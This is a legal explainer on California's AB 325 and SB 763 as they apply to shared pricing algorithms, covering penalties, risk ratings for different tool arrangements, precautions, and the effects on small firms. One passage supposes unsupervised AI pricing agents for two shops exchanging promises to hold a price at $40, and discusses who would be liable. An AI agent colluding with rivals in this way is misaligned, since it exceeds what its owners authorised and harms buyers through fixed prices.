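Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could test pricing programs in simulated markets before businesses use them, to find those that keep prices high by retaliating against price cuts. Such a rule would address harm that AB 325 does not cover, but it would be difficult to write. For example, a store that immediately matches a competitor's discount may discourage future discounts while also giving its customers a lower price.

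## What vendors and users of pricing tools must now consider

A business that violates AB 325 faces the same remedies as any other violator of the Cartwright Act. Senator Melissa Hurtado's Senate Bill 763 (SB 763), which Governor Newsom also signed, made some of those remedies harsher on January 1, 2026, the day AB 325 took effect. Attorney General Bonta supported the higher penalties, arguing that the old ones were too low to deter companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Approves Higher Penalties Under California Antitrust Law* (2025).

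### Who may sue, and for how much

Anyone injured in their business or property may sue for three times the loss. A plaintiff who wins also recovers interest, costs and a reasonable attorney's fee, according to Justia's *2011 California Code* (2011).

California lets buyers sue over price fixing even if they bought through a middleman. Suppose two coffee roasters fix their wholesale price through a shared tool, and a distributor passes the increase on to cafés. Both the cafés and the distributor can sue the roasters under California law, whereas federal law generally lets only the distributor claim damages. In *Clayworth v. Pfizer* (2010), the California Supreme Court held that a defendant generally cannot reduce a buyer's damages by showing that the buyer passed the overcharge on, though a judge can stop two sets of buyers from recovering the same money. The rule on indirect buyers matters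 less for rents, hotel rooms and gasoline, because the customer usually deals directly with a business that uses the tool.

The Attorney General and district attorneys can bring civil or criminal cases. The Attorney General can also sue on behalf of California residents for three times their total loss, minus anything a court has already awarded for the same injury (the section is reproduced by Counsel Stack). Public bodies can sue as buyers, so a city that overpaid for fuel could bring its own claim.

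SB 763 left private damages alone and changed the fines and penalties. The figures come from the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 763* (2025).

| Penalty | Before 2026 | Since January 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine, corporation | Up to $1 million, or twice the gain or loss if greater | Up to $6 million, or twice the gain or loss if greater |
| Criminal fine, individual | Up to $250,000, or twice the gain or loss if greater | Up to $1 million, or twice the gain or loss if greater |
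| Imprisonment, individual | Up to three years | Up to three years |
| Civil penalty in a case by a public prosecutor | None under the Cartwright Act | Up to $1 million per violation |

An earlier version of the bill would have allowed corporate fines of $100 million and prison terms of up to five years, according to Paul Weiss. Legislators dropped both provisions, although Troutman Pepper Locke told clients that the five-year maximum prison term had become law.

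Criminal liability extends beyond the companies that set prices to employees who knowingly carry out an unlawful scheme or supply information to further it. A revenue manager who uploads rents to a pricing tool every night commits no crime if she knows of no scheme. The Act also calls "any violation" a conspiracy against trade, so a vendor that coerced a single customer could in theory face prosecution, even though the coercion clause does not require an agreement.

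Criminal prosecutions under the Act have been rare. Pillsbury dates the last one to about 2000, but quotes a state antitrust official who said in 2024 that this would change.

### From $25 a month to an $18 million claim

Suppose ten landlords with a total of 10,000 apartments agree to follow a shared tool's recommendations, and the agreement adds $25 a month to each rent. The $25 is Calder-Wang and Kim's average estimate for 2019, and is only about 1.4 percent of an $1,800 rent. Over two years the renters overpay by $6 million, so triple damages come to $18 million.

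One of the landlords owns 500 of the apartments and has collected an extra $300,000. Under the usual rule that each conspirator is liable for the whole loss, the renters could demand the full $18 million from that landlord, 60 times what it gained. If a court convicted the landlord, the maximum fine would be $12 million, twice the renters' loss, because that exceeds the $6 million in the statute.

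Civil penalties are harder to predict because SB 763 does not specify how to count violations. The maximum would be $10 million if each landlord counted as one violation, but $10 billion if each apartment did. Paul Weiss points out that some California courts have found several violations in a single course of conduct that affected several people. The larger figure is still unlikely, because a judge or jury must consider seven factors, including willfulness, the defendant's assets and its cooperation with investigators (Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16755.1*).

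The penalties are also cumulative. California's unfair competition law allows a further $2,500 per violation, which would total $25 million if a court counted each of 10,000 apartments as one violation.

### Six common arrangements

The table rates six ways of using competitors' prices or data. The ratings assume no coercion and no express promises among the competitors.

| Arrangement | Element that decides the case | Risk |
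|---|---|---|
| A firm's own tool, fed with public prices | Use by two or more persons | Very low |
| A vendor's tool that runs separately for each client | Competitor data, then agreement | Low |
| A tool that pools clients' nonpublic data | Agreement | High |
| A tool that pools only old or aggregated data | Agreement, and whether it restrains trade | Moderate |
| A benchmark report with no recommendation | Influence on a price, then agreement | Low if the figures are general |
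| Two competitors who ask the same general AI model | Agreement | Low |

A furniture chain that uses its own program to read rivals' websites faces the least legal risk, because nobody else uses the program. The chain would lose this protection if it licensed the program to another retailer. Even without licensing it, the chain would be liable under the Act's older provisions if it set up the program to carry out a promise to a rival.

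A vendor might sell a pricing tool to thirty car washes and run a separate copy for each. A copy that uses only its owner's sales records falls outside the law because it has no competitor data. If the owners type in the prices on nearby signs, the copies probably count as one shared methodology, as Kalibrate's may. A plaintiff would then need evidence that the owners had agreed on something, and separate copies are very little evidence of an agreement.

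Section 16729(a) requires an agreement, though an unspoken one is enough. It therefore does not support Troutman Pepper Locke's warning that tacit coordination could lead to liability even without any agreement among the competing firms.

The risk is much higher if the thirty car washes send the vendor their daily sales and discounts, and the vendor uses the combined records to advise all of them. A plaintiff must still show what each owner knew and accepted about the others, but the license may provide some of this evidence, for example if the vendor uses it to tell every customer that their records will improve everyone's recommendations.

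Paul Weiss and *California Zeroes in on Common Pricing Algorithms* (JD Supra) both suggest that courts might treat such "give-to-get" terms as coercion. That reading seems strained, because the terms pressure customers to share data, not to adopt a price. They are more dangerous as evidence of an agreement to exchange information.

Older data reduce the risk because they make an agreement harder to police, but they do not remove it, since AB 325 sets no age at which competitor data stop counting. In the two-seller market, suppose the rival can see a seller's discount only in pooled records that are 13 weeks old. The seller earns an extra $112.50 a week before the rival finds out, or $1,462.50 in all. The rival would then have to hold its price at the competitive level for about 15 weeks to make the discount unprofitable, compared with two weeks if the records were a week old.

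*Algorithmic Pricing Risk* (Ryan, Loring and Lee, 2026) describes a three-month minimum age for nonpublic data as an emerging standard, based on settlements with Greystar and Cortland and RealPage's settlement in Nevada. Meeting that standard does not provide a safe harbor in California, and RealPage's federal settlement requires data to be at least 12 months old.

Aggregation hides individual prices only if enough businesses contribute. If a report gives two shops' average price as $38, the shop that charges $40 knows that the other charges $36. With twenty contributors, no shop can work out another's price from the average.

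A benchmark report that recommends nothing may still "otherwise influence" a price, and AB 325 has no exemption for such reports. Connecticut's 2026 law on rental software exempts reports that publish existing rents in aggregated form without recommending future ones, as Ryan and colleagues explain. In California, the publisher of an annual salary survey of 200 hospitals faces little risk, because the survey would reveal little about any one hospital's plans. A weekly report to four hospitals on what each pays its nurses is much riskier. Even if a court held that the report was not a common pricing algorithm, the exchange of pay data could itself be an unlawful agreement under the law that predates AB 325.

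Two bicycle shops that ask the same general AI model what to charge for a repair are unlikely to violate AB 325, because they have not agreed to anything and may not even know they are using the same model. The model's developer distributes the tool without joining an agreement or coercing anyone.

A harder question is whether a business is responsible for an agreement made by an AI agent that sets its prices without supervision, and AB 325 does not settle it. If two shops' agents exchanged messages promising to hold a price at $40, a plaintiff would argue that each agent had made an agreement on its owner's behalf, while the owners would answer that they knew nothing about it. SCOCAblog's *The limits of competition regulation in an AI-driven market* criticizes the law for targeting only explicit collusion through shared tools. That criticism is fair for programs that separately learn to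 charge high prices, but agents that exchange promises look much more like ordinary conspirators.

### Precautions that follow from the statute

Removing competitor data is the only precaution that takes a shared tool outside the definition. To do this, a user must first find out what data the tool contains. In *California Trains Its Sights On Algorithmic Collusion*, Brumfield (2026) advises companies to examine both the data the vendor takes from public sources and the data other users contribute. Pillsbury recommends listing every tool that affects prices, fees, availability, output, search rankings or pay in California. This list follows the statute's broad definitions of "price" and "commercial term".

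Giving customers real freedom to reject a recommendation reduces legal risk under both prohibitions. It makes coercion hard to prove and weakens the claim that customers have agreed to charge the vendor's prices. Pillsbury advises vendors to avoid mandatory pricing terms and to state clearly in their contracts that customers may deviate. It also suggests neutral ranking criteria, which would protect a marketplace from the claim that it hid a seller's listing as punishment. A contract term allowing customers to deviate helps little if the software makes every override slow or the vendor's staff argue with customers who override recommendations.

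The Act voids any contract that violates it, so a vendor could not enforce a clause that unlawfully required customers to charge the vendor's price. A plaintiff could still use the clause as evidence.

### Precautions that reduce litigation risk

AB 325 does not require vendors to keep their clients' data separate, but pooled data are often a plaintiff's best evidence of an agreement. Ryan and colleagues advise vendors to prepare technical documents that would show a court how the software keeps each client's data apart, and they point to Yardi's early disclosure of its source code. Preparing such documents is probably the most valuable step a vendor can take, provided that they match the code.

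Records of independent decisions serve the same purpose. The oil companies in *Aguilar* won partly because their managers could describe how each company had set its own prices. Ryan and colleagues recommend keeping a record whenever a business rejects a recommendation. But a hotel that accepts 98 recommendations out of 100 gains little from recording the two it rejected, and a rejection made just to create a record would look bad if an email revealed the motive. A short note explaining why a manager accepted a price, for example because of a festival that weekend, can be equally good evidence of independent judgment.

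Marketing needs attention because plaintiffs can read it before they can see anything else. ArentFox Schiff observes that plaintiffs suing over pricing software commonly emphasize industry adoption, higher prices and the vendor's marketing. A vendor may lawfully advertise that most hotels in a city use its product, but the claim helps a plaintiff show that each hotel knew the others used it. Cleary Gottlieb suggests that a customer's lawyers ask what the vendor claims in its marketing about competitors' use, and whether anyone at the business has discussed the tool with a competitor. Any such discussion matters more than the marketing, because a conversation between rivals can itself be part of an agreement.

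Ryan and colleagues recommend that vendors track how often customers accept recommendations and look for suspicious correlations in their prices. But competitors' prices move together for many innocent reasons, and a vendor that contacts the customers with the lowest acceptance rates could appear to be enforcing a cartel. Their checklist also advises against applying prices automatically. AB 325 contains no such rule, and a supermarket with thousands of prices can hardly review each one by hand, though it can set its own limits and review the recommendations that fall outside them.

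Vendors and customers are also likely to argue over indemnities, which are promises by one party to cover the other's losses. An indemnity shifts the cost of a violation but does not make a violation less likely. A small vendor's indemnity would be worth little to a landlord facing an $18 million claim.

### Product changes and official guidance in 2026

There is little public evidence that vendors redesigned their products because of AB 325. RealPage changed its software under a nationwide federal settlement. PricePoint, which sells pricing software to hotels, used the California law in January to promote "independent pricing intelligence" over systems that follow competitors' prices (*When Regulation Meets Revenue Management*, 2026), but this marketing is weak evidence that it changed its software.

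Tractor Zoom, whose software helps dealers price used farm and construction equipment, gave a more detailed response. In *California AB 325* (2026), the company told dealers that its outside lawyers had reviewed the law and that its product was designed "to inform, not to prescribe". It rightly warned dealers outside California that they could face claims over sales to California buyers.

Tractor Zoom's legal argument is weaker. AB 325's definition covers tools that merely influence a price, and the law does not draw the explicit line the company described between tools that inform human decisions and tools that replace them. Pooling anonymized records of actual sales, which the company presented as a better foundation than list prices from competitors' websites, may well produce better estimates. But it carries more antitrust risk than reading public advertisements, because dealers normally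 keep their sale prices from rivals.

The Attorney General does not appear to have published guidance on AB 325 or brought a case under section 16729. The closest thing to official guidance is the Division of Petroleum Market Oversight's letter to the gasoline industry, which quotes the law without interpreting it.

In January 2026, California Attorney General Bonta's office announced in *On Data Privacy Day, Attorney General Bonta Focuses on Surveillance Pricing* that it was sending letters to retailers, grocers and hotels with a significant online presence. The letters mainly concern the use of customers' personal data to set individual prices, which is a privacy issue, but the office also asks what each company is doing to comply with laws on algorithmic pricing and competition. King & Spalding's *California Attorney General Launches Surveillance Pricing Investigation Targeting Grocers,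 Hotels and Retailers* warns that the inquiry may therefore cover compliance with AB 325.

The lack of a public case so far proves little, because Bonta's office reached its first settlement from a similar inquiry into streaming services 21 months after announcing that inquiry in January 2024.

### Will small firms lose useful tools?

Troutman Pepper Locke reports that industry groups fear vague standards will discourage smaller businesses from using pricing tools, including tools that rely on public prices. The reply is that using a shared tool without an agreement or coercion remains lawful. Morgan Lewis interprets the coercion clause as an attempt to avoid sweeping liability for unwitting users. In *No, AB 325 doesn’t ban pricing software*, the California Apartment Association tells landlords that claims of a ban "are not accurate". The association had opposed an earlier version of the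 bill unless legislators amended it, so it had no obvious reason to play down the final version's effects.

The reply is correct about the law, but it doesn't fully address the fear. Suppose a motel earns an extra $3,000 a year with a shared tool, and defending an antitrust suit would cost $200,000. If the owner thinks the chance of a suit is above 1.5 percent a year, he or she would expect to save money by giving up the tool, even if the motel were certain to win. Overstated warnings make owners more likely to give up these tools. Alston & Bird, for example, put "Prohibits Shared Pricing Algorithms" in the title of its client advisory.

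A single motel is probably much less likely to be sued, since plaintiffs have mostly pursued vendors and large companies, which can pay large judgments. Small firms may still be affected indirectly if vendors raise their fees to cover legal costs or stop serving California.

There appear to be no published figures on how many small firms have stopped using a pricing tool since January 2026. A cautious owner can choose a tool that uses only the business's own records, but then has to check competitors' prices by hand.
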